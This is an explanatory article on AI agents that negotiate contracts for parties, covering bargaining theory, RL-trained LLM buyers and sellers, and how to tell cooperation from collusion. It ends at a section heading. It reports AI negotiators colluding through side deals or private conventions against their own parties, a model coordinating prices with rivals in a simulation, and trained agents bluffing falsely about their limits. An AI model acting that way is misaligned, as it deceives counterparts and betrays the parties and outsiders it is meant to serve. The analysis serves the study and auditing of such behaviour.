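# Bargaining between learned negotiating agents, and checking their agreements for collusion

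## Parties, negotiators and contracts

In delegated bargaining, two people or organisations that could both gain from a contract but want different terms each have a representative negotiate for them. Lawyers, sports agents and union officials have long done this work. Software now does it too, including software that learned to bargain by reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries different actions and shifts towards those that earned a higher numerical reward.

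A *party* is the person or organisation that the contract binds. A *negotiator* is the software agent that makes, rejects and accepts proposals for one party. If the negotiator agrees to a ruinous price, the party has to pay it. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one side (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) whose conduct it can't fully watch and whose aims may differ from its own. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) applies that framework to AI systems that act for end-users in digital markets.

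Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a one-week classified market among 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee about what they would sell, what they hoped to buy and at what prices, and the answers went into the instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without asking anyone for approval. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees then met and handed over the goods.

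In the *Supply Chain Management League* of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), each competing program handles buying and selling for a simulated factory that trades with other firms. Each contract is between two of these agents, and only they see its terms. Many commercial negotiations are also private and between two parties, so anyone who wants to check a contract afterwards needs a record of how the negotiators reached it.

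### Contracts as scores

A contract usually has several terms. Take three: price, delivery date and length of warranty. A negotiator can't do much with "get me a good deal", so before the talks the party declares its *stated interests*. These are its limits (no price above a certain figure, say) and a way of scoring each possible contract. The simplest way gives points for each term and adds them up:

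$$u(c) = v_{\text{price}}(c) + v_{\text{delivery}}(c) + v_{\text{warranty}}(c)$$

Here $c$ is a contract, $u(c)$ is the party's score for it, and each $v$ is the number of points that the party gives to one term. Adding the points assumes that the value of one term doesn't depend on the others. This assumption is often false, and the problem gets worse when a party has several negotiations open at once. For example, a second shipment of steel is worth little to a plant that can only process one, so ANAC lets a factory's scores in one negotiation depend on what happens in its other negotiations.

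Stated interests can also be incomplete. Anthropic's interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The agent may have done well by the scores in its instructions. Anyone who checks a contract against stated interests will miss the interests that the party didn't mention.

One party's scores can be used to compare two contracts for that party, but comparing scores between parties requires a further assumption about what the scales mean. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), a founding paper of the mathematical theory of bargaining, uses numerical scores for each person's preferences. Multiplying all of one person's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they represent. So a 70 for one party and a 58 for the other doesn't mean that the first is happier.

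Each party can also refuse to sign. The *disagreement point* is the set of scores the parties get if they sign nothing, and a party's *gain* from a contract is its score for the contract minus its score at the disagreement point. A party with a negative gain would have done better not to sign. Nash shifts each party's scale so that the disagreement point is zero, which makes score and gain equal. The example below keeps them separate because real parties rarely state their interests on such a scale.

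### A buyer and a supplier

Suppose one firm wants to buy electric motors and another makes them. Both firms and all the numbers that follow are invented. Each firm scores contracts from 0 to 100. If the talks fail, the buyer keeps ordering from its current source and the supplier sells its capacity elsewhere. Each firm scores that outcome at 30, so the disagreement point is (30, 30), with the buyer's score first. The buyer's negotiator makes the first proposal, the two negotiators alternate, and the record contains seven proposals.

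| Proposal | Made for | Buyer's score | Supplier's score | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Buyer | 90 | 20 | +60 | −10 |
| P2 | Supplier | 20 | 92 | −10 | +62 |
| P3 | Buyer | 70 | 50 | +40 | +20 |
| P4 | Supplier | 45 | 88 | +15 | +58 |
| P5 | Buyer | 61 | 63 | +31 | +33 |
| P6 | Supplier | 58 | 70 | +28 | +40 |
| P7 | Buyer | 50 | 55 | +20 | +25 |

P1 and P2 are only opening demands. Under P1 the supplier scores 20, ten points less than it would get with no deal, and the same is true of the buyer under P2. The other five all leave both parties better off than no deal.

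P7 has a different defect: both firms would prefer either of two other proposals on the record, P5 and P6. P5 gives the buyer 11 points more than P7 and the supplier 8 more. P6 gives the buyer 8 more and the supplier 15 more. The firms disagree about which of the two is better, because moving from P5 to P6 loses the buyer 3 points and gains the supplier 7.

A contract is *Pareto-efficient* when no available contract gives one party more without giving another less. Of the seven proposals, only P7 fails this test. P1 and P2 pass because any move away from P1 leaves the buyer worse off, and any move away from P2 leaves the supplier worse off. Efficiency therefore rules out waste, but an efficient contract can still be very unfair to one party. Efficiency also depends on which contracts count as available. The seven recorded proposals form the *candidate set*, from which the final agreement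 may be chosen, but there could be an eighth contract, better than P6 for both firms, that neither negotiator thought of. A *selection rule* picks one final contract from the candidate set, and reasonable rules give different results for P3 to P6.

When a contract has several terms, the parties can trade one term for another in a way that leaves both worse off. This can't happen when price is the only term, because whatever the buyer loses the supplier gains. Here is one way P6 and P7 could have got their scores, with the same price in both.

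| Term | P6 | P7 | Buyer's points, P6 → P7 | Supplier's points, P6 → P7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | unchanged | unchanged | 24 → 24 | 38 → 38 |
| Delivery | 3 weeks | 1 week | 22 → 26 | 17 → 0 |
| Warranty | 24 months | 12 months | 12 → 0 | 15 → 17 |
| Total | | | 58 → 50 | 70 → 55 |

In P7 the supplier rushes an order at great expense for a buyer that hardly cares about getting it two weeks sooner. In return the buyer gives up a year of warranty that mattered to it and would have cost the supplier almost nothing. Nash gives an example in which a similar difference in values leads to a good trade. Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and Jack gives Bill a pen that is worth 1 to Jack and 10 to Bill. Much of the skill in bargaining over several terms lies in finding the ones that are worth much more to one party than to the other.

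### Alternating offers

In the example, one side proposes and the other either accepts or rejects and makes the next proposal. This procedure is called alternating offers, and the standard analysis is Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players divide a pie of size 1 and can bargain for as many rounds as they like, but they lose by waiting. In the most quoted version, each player has a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A share that arrives one round later is worth only $d_1$ times as much to the first proposer, and $d_2$ times as much to the second.

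Let $x$ be the share that the first player can secure when it is that player's turn to propose, and $y$ the share that the second player can secure on its own turn. The first player wants to keep as much as possible and has to leave the second just enough to make waiting pointless. Waiting would bring the second player $y$ a round later, which is worth $d_2 y$ now. So

$$1 - x = d_2\, y \qquad\text{and, by the same reasoning with the roles swapped,}\qquad 1 - y = d_1\, x.$$

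Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$x = \frac{1 - d_2}{1 - d_1 d_2}.$$

With both discount factors at 0.9 this is 0.1/0.19, or about 52.6%. The first player offers the other 47.4%. By refusing, the second player could get 52.6% in the next round, which at a discount of 0.9 is worth 47.4% today, so it has nothing to gain from refusing and accepts at once. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome in which neither player could do better by changing plan at any point in the game, even at points that play never reaches. (A slightly comic feature of this theory of haggling is that nobody haggles.)

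Moving first helps a player slightly here, but being patient helps much more. If the second player's discount factor drops to 0.8 while the first player's stays at 0.9, the first player takes 71.4%. If the two factors are swapped, the first player gets 35.7%. The kind of impatience also matters. In another version of Rubinstein's model, each player loses a fixed amount every round, and the first proposer takes the entire pie if they lose even slightly less per round than the other player.

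Learned negotiators break the assumptions behind the formula in several ways, and some of the breaks are large.

To make the calculation, each player has to know how the other values the pie and how much the other minds waiting. The buyer's negotiator in the example has the buyer's scores and can only guess at the supplier's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey published in 2025, explains that a negotiator that doesn't know what the other side will accept has to weigh a better deal against a bigger risk of refusal, and will sometimes ask for too much and lose a deal that would have suited both. It cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem that no procedure can guarantee efficient trade between a buyer and a seller who each keep their own valuation private. It adds that more capable AI may not remove this problem by default, because the problem comes from the incentive to hide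 information. P7 therefore doesn't by itself show collusion, since two honest negotiators can miss a better contract when neither knows what the other will accept.

The number of rounds also has to be unlimited, and software negotiations usually have a deadline. Suppose both factors stay at 0.9 but the pie vanishes if there is no agreement after a fixed number of rounds. With one round, the first player takes everything. With two, the second player makes the final offer, and the first can keep only 10%. With three, the first player gets 91%. These swings shrink slowly, and the first player still gets about 34% with a ten-round limit and 69% with an eleven-round limit. Adding one round to a configuration setting that no party looked at could therefore shift about a third of the pie.

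Nash assumed that his bargainers were highly rational, equal in skill and fully informed of each other's preferences, and he called this an idealisation. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports large differences in skill between AI agents. In Anthropic's market, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when a stronger model did the selling and for $38 when a weaker one did.

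Two more assumptions are easier to miss. The first is that the players' payoffs during a disagreement are fixed. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the payoffs in each round without agreement depend on what the players do in that round, as when a union can strike or a supplier can slow down an existing order. They found that there can then be many predicted outcomes instead of one. The second assumption is that no player can bind itself in advance. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. A negotiator that could prove it would refuse anything under 70 would reduce the negotiation to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

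The formula is still useful for seeing where bargaining power comes from, but it is a bad benchmark for suspecting collusion. The first proposer could get 70% because of a deadline, a more patient party or a better model on one side.

### Cooperation, side deals and collusion

On the way to P6, each negotiator opens with a demand that would leave the other party worse off than no deal, then makes concessions in response to the other. The buyer's negotiator asks for 90 points for its party, then 70, then 61; the supplier's asks for 92, then 88, then 70. They exchange messages that outsiders don't see, each one's moves depend on the other's, and both accept the same document, which leaves both parties better off than no deal. A statistical test for coordination would flag this record even though nothing has gone wrong.

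Every successful negotiation involves coordination. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash used "cooperative" for situations in which two people with partly conflicting interests can discuss them and agree on an enforceable joint plan. Evidence that two negotiators coordinated is therefore not, on its own, evidence of anything improper.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, call the task of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem. They add that it can be hard to tell whether agents coordinated in the first place, because agents with similar designs or shared training data can behave alike without coordinating. For example, two negotiators built on the same model might both concede eight points a round because the model tends to concede at that rate.

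A *side deal* would be improper. It is an undisclosed exchange between negotiators, outside the contract, that at least one party would reject if it knew about it. Suppose the buyer's negotiator accepts P4, which gives the buyer 45, although it could have had P6, which gives the buyer 58. In return, the supplier's negotiator promises to bargain less hard in a separate negotiation next week, where the buyer's negotiator acts for a different client. The buyer loses 13 points for the other client's benefit, yet each contract looks ordinary when read alone.

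Each part of that definition excludes something harmless. A volume rebate written into the contract is excluded because it isn't outside the contract. A negotiator that keeps its party's lowest acceptable price secret from the other side is excluded because it exchanges nothing and its party would approve. If both firms authorise their negotiators to swap delivery costs in confidence to find contracts like P6, the exchange is outside the contract, but neither firm would reject it. The last condition is the hardest to check because it depends on how a party would respond to something it never heard of, and the party's stated interests are usually the best evidence available.

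*Collusion* is a wider term. It means coordination by some negotiators for an aim of their own, at the expense of a party they represent or of others the process was meant to serve. The *coalition* is the group of negotiators suspected of colluding or known to be doing so. A side deal is one way to collude, but two negotiators could also drift into collusion without any exchange, if both had learned in training that soft bargaining against each other closes talks quickly and that quick closure is rewarded. An aim of their own need not resemble a human motive. It is enough that what the software pursues differs from what its party asked for. A side deal can also occur without collusion, as when a negotiator leaks its party's confidential cost figures to win that party a better price. The party might strongly object, but this isn't collusion because the negotiator was working for that party.

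Collusion has no settled definition. Chassang and Ortner, reviewing the economics, note that game theory, industrial organisation and case law use related but different definitions, which makes discussion across the fields delicate. Several recent AI papers, including Idowu and colleagues' and *Colosseum* (2026), treat collusion as undesired or undesirable cooperation, without specifying who must find it so. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) says that agents collude when they secretly coordinate in ways that depart from the system designer's intended rules and benefit at the expense of others. This definition works for a platform with one owner but fits delegated bargaining less well, since the two parties may each have hired a negotiator from a different firm and there may be no common designer.

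Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal definition, in which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) objects to the conditions about benefit and harm, because when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, their collusion left no agent worse off and none obviously better off. It also objects that the definition doesn't require the agents to communicate. The first objection seems right, and it is a reason to look for the victim among parties and outsiders instead of among the agents. The second is weaker, because the 2026 paper allows communication to be implicit, and if watching each other's moves counts, requiring communication excludes very little.

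Who the victim is matters in practice. In the P4 story it is the buyer, whom one of the colluding negotiators represents. Suppose instead that the final contract is P7. The buyer's negotiator had an offer worth 58 points and answered with one worth 50, so its *regret*, how much better it could have done by making another available choice with everything else unchanged, is 8 points. Both firms do worse than under P6, and if a side deal lies behind this, both are victims of their own negotiators. A software bug or a badly learned estimate of the warranty's value would produce the same numbers, and telling these explanations apart takes further tests. But the harm is visible in the scores, so an *audit*, a check by someone who is not one of the negotiators, can start from them.

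Collusion can also harm a third party left out of the bargain, and the parties behind the colluding agents may benefit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. A study by Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations where both adopted it, and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. Station owners gained at drivers' expense, but the collusion is only inferred from margins, and there is no record of one program making an agreement with another. A law paper, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), gives a more explicit case second-hand. According to the testing firm Andon Labs, the model Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common price levels to its rivals and later wrote to itself that "my pricing coordination worked."

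Something similar can happen between a buyer and a supplier. Suppose the motors go into lifts, and the two negotiators agree on a cheaper bearing that will fail after the warranty ends, when the building owners have to pay for it. Both firms could score that contract above P6. A check against the two parties' stated interests would not catch the problem, because the building owners never stated any. Under the definition, only those whom the process was meant to serve, such as the taxpayer in a public purchase, can be victims of collusion. A rival motor-maker who lost the order is also worse off, but that is ordinary competition. Human institutions sometimes appoint people to protect those the process is meant to serve. In large construction projects, as Idowu and colleagues describe, independent "probity advisors" sit in on procurement meetings and bid evaluations solely to see that no one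 makes a side deal or plays favourites.

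## Training negotiators with reinforcement learning

A negotiating program can be trained to copy people. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 typed conversations in which pairs of online workers divided up books, hats and balls. Each worker had private point values for the items, which added up to 10 for the whole pile, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers used *supervised learning*, or learning from examples of the right answer, to train a neural network to predict what a worker would write next. The network wrote fluent English but bargained poorly because it gave in too easily.

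To fix this, they used reinforcement learning. The network held about 4,000 practice negotiations with a frozen copy of itself, and its reward was the points it scored. Its average score against the copy rose from 5.4 to 7.1. The 2026 language-model negotiators described below skip the first stage and go straight to reinforcement learning, because they start from models that can already hold a conversation.

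### One negotiation, step by step

Reinforcement learning changes a program's *policy*, the rule that picks an action given what the program has observed. In a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities for the next word. An *episode* is one complete negotiation. Training repeatedly runs some episodes with the current policy, scores each one, and shifts the policy towards the behaviour in the higher-scoring episodes.

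Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this loop to a buyer that haggles over the price of one product at a time. The buyer is Qwen3-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The products come from Amazon listings, with 802 used for training and 128 held back for testing.

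Before each message, the buyer sees the conversation so far, the product's description and list price, and its own budget. It doesn't see the seller's cost, which is the lowest price the seller may accept, and the seller doesn't see the budget. The buyer then writes a message in three parts: private reasoning, which the software deletes before passing the message on; a sentence or two of talk; and a formal action. The action is to offer a price, accept the seller's latest price, reject it, or quit. Only the action counts towards a deal, so a simple program can determine what the two sides agreed without interpreting the talk.

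The episode ends when either side accepts or quits, or after six rounds of one message each. It also ends at once if the buyer offers more than its budget or gets the message format wrong.

The seller is another copy of Qwen3-30B. Language models sometimes sell below cost by mistake, and a buyer in training could learn to provoke that mistake instead of learning to bargain. The software therefore intercepts any seller reply that breaks the cost limit, so every completed deal is at or above cost.

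Other learned negotiators exchange structured proposals and use no language. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Leiden, covers such agents. In the motor example, an agent of this kind would observe P6 as a price, a delivery time of 3 weeks and a warranty of 24 months, along with the 58 points that this contract gives the buyer. It would act by accepting or by choosing the settings of its next proposal. Designers have often built these agents from separate modules: one estimates what the other side values, another sets how much to concede, and a third searches for a contract of the resulting value. Renting replaces the modules with a single policy, a graph neural network (a type of network that can take in structures of varying size) that learns all three jobs at once. This removes a lot of hand-made design but makes the agent's behaviour harder to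 explain. Renting thinks the field may have to accept that for complex negotiations anyway.

### The reward

When the buyer closes a deal, Liu and colleagues' reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

where $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the price they agree on. They clip the result to the range from −1 to 1. An episode without a deal scores 0, and an offer over budget or a badly formatted message scores −1.

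Suppose the buyer's budget is $50, the seller's cost is $30 and the price is $36. There is $20 to divide and the buyer saves $14 of it, so the buyer's reward is 14/20, or 0.7. At a price of $30 the reward would be 1, and at $50 it would be 0.

For some products, the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, so the buyer should walk away. If the budget is $30, the cost is $40, and the buyer accepts a price of $42, the formula gives −12/10, or −1.2, which clipping raises to −1. Every such deal scores exactly −1, however bad it is, although Liu and colleagues describe the reward in these cases as lying between −1 and 0. The seller never goes below cost, so the price exceeds the budget by at least the gap between budget and cost, and the fraction is always −1 or lower. The identical scores probably do little harm, because the buyer only has to learn that walking away is better than any of these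 deals.

Scoring no deal as zero makes a strong assumption about the disagreement point, which is that the buyer's party is exactly as well off with no deal as it would be if it paid its whole budget. If a firm's production line would stop without the motors, failing to agree should score well below zero. A negotiator trained with a score of zero would walk away from that supplier too readily.

Liu and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, meaning that a program computes the score from the record without anyone judging the negotiation. The computation uses the seller's cost, which is available in a simulator but which a real supplier would not disclose. Comparing deals on a single product doesn't require the cost, since the lowest price is always best for the buyer. But dividing the score by the gap between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost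 puts cheap and expensive products on the same scale, so they count equally in training.

### Updating the policy

A reward of 0.3 means little by itself. It's a good result if the buyer usually gets nothing and a poor one if it usually gets 0.6. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network to predict what score to expect. Liu and colleagues use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which instead runs several episodes from the same starting point and compares each with the average of the group:

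$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of episode $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward, and $A_i$ is the episode's *advantage*. Many versions also divide by the spread of rewards within the group. The update makes the words the buyer wrote in an episode more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In an invented example, eight negotiations over one product end in one over-budget offer (−1), three failures to reach a deal (0), and four deals worth 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The average is 0.075, so the best deal has an advantage of 0.625 and the worst deal 0.025, while failing to reach a deal has an advantage of −0.075 and the over-budget offer −1.075. At this stage, training makes almost any deal within budget more likely. Once the group's average has risen to 0.6, a deal worth 0.5 has an advantage of −0.1, and training makes it less likely.

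Liu and colleagues train for 60 iterations, each with 64 products and eight negotiations per product, for a total of about 31,000 practice negotiations. The reward comes only at the end of a negotiation and applies to everything the buyer wrote, including its prices, talk and private reasoning. A pointless remark in a successful negotiation therefore becomes a little more likely, along with the rest of the buyer's text. Over many negotiations these accidental effects should mostly cancel out, while habits that tend to go with good prices are reinforced repeatedly.

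### Four phases of learning

The untrained buyer opens with an offer close to its budget. Over the first 12 iterations, its opening offers fall steeply and its reward rises. It also stops exceeding its budget within the first few iterations, probably because the penalty for doing so is large.

Between iterations 12 and 20, the buyer opens with offers so low that the seller keeps refusing. Negotiations drag on, and the share that end in a deal drops to its lowest point in the run. The reward stalls because a few excellent deals only offset the many failed negotiations that earn zero reward. From iteration 20 to 30, the opening offers rise slightly and deals become common again.

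After iteration 30 the opening offers fall again, but this time the deal rate holds at around 90%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to persuasion: the buyer has learned to keep the seller talking while it pushes the price down. The curves are consistent with that explanation, but also with the buyer having simply learned how low this particular seller will go and how many times it will refuse first. Removing the buyer's talk and leaving only its prices would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such experiment.

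One of the test products, a cologne, shows how much the buyer's behaviour changed. The list price is $70, the buyer's budget $56 and the seller's cost $23.24. The untrained buyer offers $50, the seller asks for $60, and the buyer announces that it will pay $56, its maximum. The seller accepts, and the buyer's reward is 0. The trained buyer offers $10, then $25, then $30, and gets the cologne for $30, earning a reward of 0.79.

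The trained buyer's $10 opening seems to come from its instructions. Every buyer's standing instructions include a sample message in which someone haggling over an apple mentions a tight budget and asks for $10, and the trained buyer opened the same way. Reinforcement learning makes some of the outputs a model already produces more common, and here it seems to have made copying the sample more common. The seller also helped the buyer by saying in its first reply that it couldn't go below $30, which became the final price.

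### Results against other sellers

For the final test, Liu and colleagues ran four negotiations over each of the 128 held-back products. They also tested the buyer against sellers it had never negotiated with. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the others were the same Qwen3-30B seller with an extra paragraph instructing it to plead desperately, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse nearly every offer.

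| Seller | Qwen buyer before training | Qwen buyer after training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, as in training | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-30B, pleading | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-30B, insulting | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.13 or 0.23 |
| Qwen3-30B, unyielding | −0.37 | 0.12 | 0.00 or 0.03 |

All the numbers are average rewards. The last column has two values where the paper's main text and appendix give different figures. The trained buyer leads by a wide margin with either value. It also beat far larger models on the standard test, including the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2-Thinking, which scored 0.34.

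The trained buyer's reward fell by nearly half when GPT-5.4 replaced Qwen as the seller. Most of the drop probably reflects a tougher opponent rather than skill specific to the Qwen seller, because GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by slightly more than half. The two buyers differed more in how often they closed deals. Against the Qwen seller, both closed about 92%. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, GPT-5.4 still closed 91%, but the trained buyer closed only 75%. The trained buyer's hard bargaining was still worthwhile on average, but it more often pushed too far and lost the deal.

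### Several buyers and several products

The buyer in the earlier study had only one seller, so it never had to decide whom to talk to. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a seller, a Qwen3-30B model with one item and three possible buyers. The buyers are frozen copies of the earlier study's buyer, and none sees the others' conversations. The seller can send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it can't negotiate to the end with all three.

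The seller's reward is the share it captures of the margin between cost and list price, with 0 for no sale and −1 for breaking a rule, such as quoting a price below cost. The three buyers, in random order, have budgets of 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price. The software restricts every buyer's opening offer to 25–30% of the list price, so the seller can infer almost nothing about a buyer's budget from it.

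The seller learned in three stages over 72 updates, using CISPO, a method related to GRPO. In the first 12 updates, it stopped selling below cost, which it had been doing in about a quarter of episodes. From then until update 30, it closed more deals, but at prices barely above cost, and it talked to fewer buyers. After that, it talked to more buyers again, and both its prices and the share of sales that went to the richest buyer rose.

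On the test products, the trained seller's average reward was 0.58, against 0.12 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. The trained seller sold to the richest buyer in 99.5% of its deals. GPT-5.1 did so in only 38%, even though it contacted nearly all the buyers. Evidently the seller also had to hold its price long enough to see who would raise their bid.

The 99.5% is due in large part to the set-up, though. In training, exactly one buyer could always pay the full list price, so waiting for that buyer was always a sound plan. Liu and colleagues also tested the seller with five buyers whose budgets were drawn at random from the whole range and who chose their own opening offers. The share of sales to the richest buyer fell to 71%. GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning reached 69% while talking to barely more than one buyer on average, because the richest buyer now made the highest opening offer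 64% of the time. The trained seller still earned more reward, but its lead over GPT-5.1 with high reasoning shrank to 0.54 against 0.40, and it closed 71% of deals, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1.

In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the seller three similar products as well as three buyers, each of whom will buy at most one, so each sale also removes a buyer. In one test episode, the products are video recorders, and the seller accepts Buyer 1's offer of $140 for the first recorder after a single exchange. This sale was part of the best possible matching, even though Buyer 2 would have paid up to $193 for the same recorder. Buyer 2 would also have paid the full list price for the second recorder, which has the biggest margin of the three, and couldn't buy both. The seller accepted Buyer 1's offer without knowing any of these valuations.

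The reward here is the margin from all sales divided by the margin from selling everything at list price, again with −1 for rule-breaking. Training raised the average from −0.33 to 0.41. Much of the gain came from obeying the rules, which the untrained model broke in 43% of episodes and the trained one in 1.3%. The best of the larger models, Kimi-K2.6 with extended thinking, scored 0.38, so the trained seller's lead was much narrower than in the other two studies. The trained seller sold 65% of its items, fewer than any of the larger models, but at better margins. It had also offered the item to the matching buyer in 84% of the pairs in the best matching, against 56% for Kimi. The reward has no term for matching, but the seller learned to do it because good matches bring in more money.

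### Who the negotiator practises against

In all these experiments only one side learns. This makes the problem much simpler than it looks, because it is technically a single-agent problem even though two agents are talking. A frozen seller is part of the environment, like the list price. Its replies to the same message in the same situation always come from the same distribution, so each policy the buyer might adopt has a fixed average reward, and training can move towards a policy with a higher one.

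The drawback is that the learner gets good at beating that opponent, partly by learning its weaknesses. Lewis and colleagues measured this by also testing their network on people. With failed talks counted as zero, the version that only copied people averaged 4.7 points against human partners. The version with reinforcement learning averaged 4.3, although it had easily beaten the frozen copy. Adding planning, in which the network simulates how the conversation might continue before it speaks, raised the average to 8.3 against the copy but only to 4.6 against people. This version outscored its human partners, who averaged 4.2, but 43% of its negotiations ended without a deal.

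The main problem was that the network tended to repeat the same demand in new words. The frozen copy it practiced against would eventually accept, but people often preferred to leave without a deal. More practice against the copy would not have taught the network to expect this, because the copy never behaved that way.

The obvious remedy is to train against a pool of different opponents. If the mix stays fixed, this is still a single-agent problem, but the agent doesn't know which opponent it is facing. A trick that works on one opponent in ten now helps in only a tenth of the episodes. In Renting's experiments, agents trained against a variety of opponents, including entries from the ANAC competitions, and their performance carried over to opponents and negotiation scenarios they hadn't met in training. He also warns that the entries may not represent the variety of real-world negotiators,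 particularly humans, so the agents' behaviour with them could be unpredictable. Liu and colleagues' five-buyer test also used a pool, but its three kinds of buyer were snapshots taken ten iterations apart in the same training run, and they probably behaved in much the same way.

Renting suggests *self-play* as a next step, in which the agent practises against itself and both sides keep learning. No one then has to assemble a pool of opponents, and the opponent improves as the learner does. Self-play has been very successful in Go. Lewis and colleagues also call their own training self-play, but they kept the partner frozen because updating both sides had made the language drift away from human English.

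When both negotiators are learning, a tactic that works for one can stop working because the other adapts. Suppose the buyer's negotiator in the motor example learns that the supplier's negotiator gives way after two refusals, and starts refusing twice every time. If the supplier's negotiator is also learning, training will push it to hold out for a third refusal. The tactic that got the buyer P3 last week now ends in no deal, even though the buyer's negotiator hasn't changed. The two may settle into a stable pattern or keep cycling through tactics as each adapts to the other. Liu and colleagues leave this question open in their multi-buyer study, and name cycles of increasingly extreme opening prices as one possibility.

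The other difficulty is that partners who learn together can develop conventions that nobody else shares. If the buyer's negotiator always refused everything after offering a price ending in 7, the supplier's negotiator would learn to treat the 7 as a final offer, which would save several rounds. A negotiator from another firm wouldn't know what the 7 meant. A reward based on price doesn't require the messages to be in English or the words to have their normal meanings. Unlike Go players, whose interests are directly opposed, negotiators can gain from a private understanding, since both lose if the talks fail. Such a convention is harmless if it only saves time, but it also lets the negotiators communicate in a way that the parties they represent can't understand.

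A frozen partner limits the drift because it responds usefully only to language it learned before it was frozen. To limit drift further, Lewis and colleagues made one supervised update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement updates. Many training runs for language models include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Liu and colleagues set this penalty to zero in the single-buyer study, so the frozen seller was the main thing that kept the buyer writing in ordinary English.

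One compromise is to alternate, training one side while the other is frozen and then swapping. In their three studies, Liu and colleagues trained a buyer against an ordinary seller, then trained sellers against that buyer. Nobody has yet continued this series by training a new buyer against the improved sellers.

### What the reward leaves out

The reward in these studies ignores the other side's gain. When price is the only term, this wastes nothing as long as the parties agree, but it matters when hard bargaining makes talks fail. In the motor example, suppose the buyer's negotiator can either have P6 for certain, a gain of 28, or hold out for P3, a gain of 40, with a 30% risk that the talks collapse. Holding out also gains the buyer 28 on average (0.7 × 40), so the reward favours neither option, but it cuts the supplier's average gain from 40 to 14. If P3 were worth slightly more to the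 buyer, training would push the negotiator towards holding out, and both firms would go without a contract 30% of the time.

This is roughly what happened with the GPT-5.4 seller, where the trained buyer earned more than GPT-5.4 did but left 16 more negotiations in every hundred without a deal. Renting reports a similar pattern among structured negotiators, where even the top performer in one of his tournaments failed to reach agreement about 11% of the time. He points out that adding the other side's gain to the reward is not an easy fix, because a selfish agent can easily exploit one rewarded for the joint result.

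When a contract has several terms, a selfish reward can still lead to some generosity. Proposing P6 instead of P7 makes the supplier more likely to accept, which helps the buyer too. But the buyer's negotiator only has to offer enough for the supplier to sign. If two contracts both give the buyer 58 points and the supplier would sign either, the buyer's negotiator gets the same reward whether the supplier gets 70 points or 40. Liu and colleagues' experiments can't show how a trained negotiator would behave here because they cover only price. The multi-buyer study lists delivery and warranty terms as future work.

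The reward also leaves out people outside the talks. This hardly matters in haggling over a cologne, because no term in that contract could push a cost onto someone else, but the motor contract has such a term. If both firms score the version with the cheaper bearing higher, training will favour it, because the building owners' repair bills don't affect the score. This can happen even if neither negotiator has learned anything about harming the owners and the two exchange nothing in secret. To prevent it, someone has to put the owners' interests into the reward or remove the cheap bearing from the permitted terms before training starts.

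The training update also doesn't depend on whether the agent's statements are true, and trained agents have already made false ones. The trained buyer offered $30 for the cologne and said "I can go no higher", with $26 of its budget left. In the multi-buyer study, the trained seller told a buyer that it couldn't accept less than the list price of $34.99, and later sold to the same buyer for $32.50. Lewis and colleagues found that their network would pretend to want an item that was worth nothing to it, so that it could "concede" the item later. Nobody programmed the agents to do this. If negotiations that contain a bluff tend to end at better prices, the update makes bluffing more common.

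Some parties would be happy with this bluffing, since human hagglers say much the same things. But each practice episode ends with the deal, and the next one starts with no memory of it. A bluff therefore can't hurt the buyer later, whereas a supplier who catches a real customer bluffing may remember it at the next renewal. The simulator stores the true budget, so a designer could penalise false statements about it, but a program would then have to interpret the talk, which the formal actions were meant to avoid. None of the three rewards includes such a penalty. Anyone who tried to infer the buyer's limit from the cologne conversation would put it at $30, when it was $56.

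## Testing how well a negotiator serves its party

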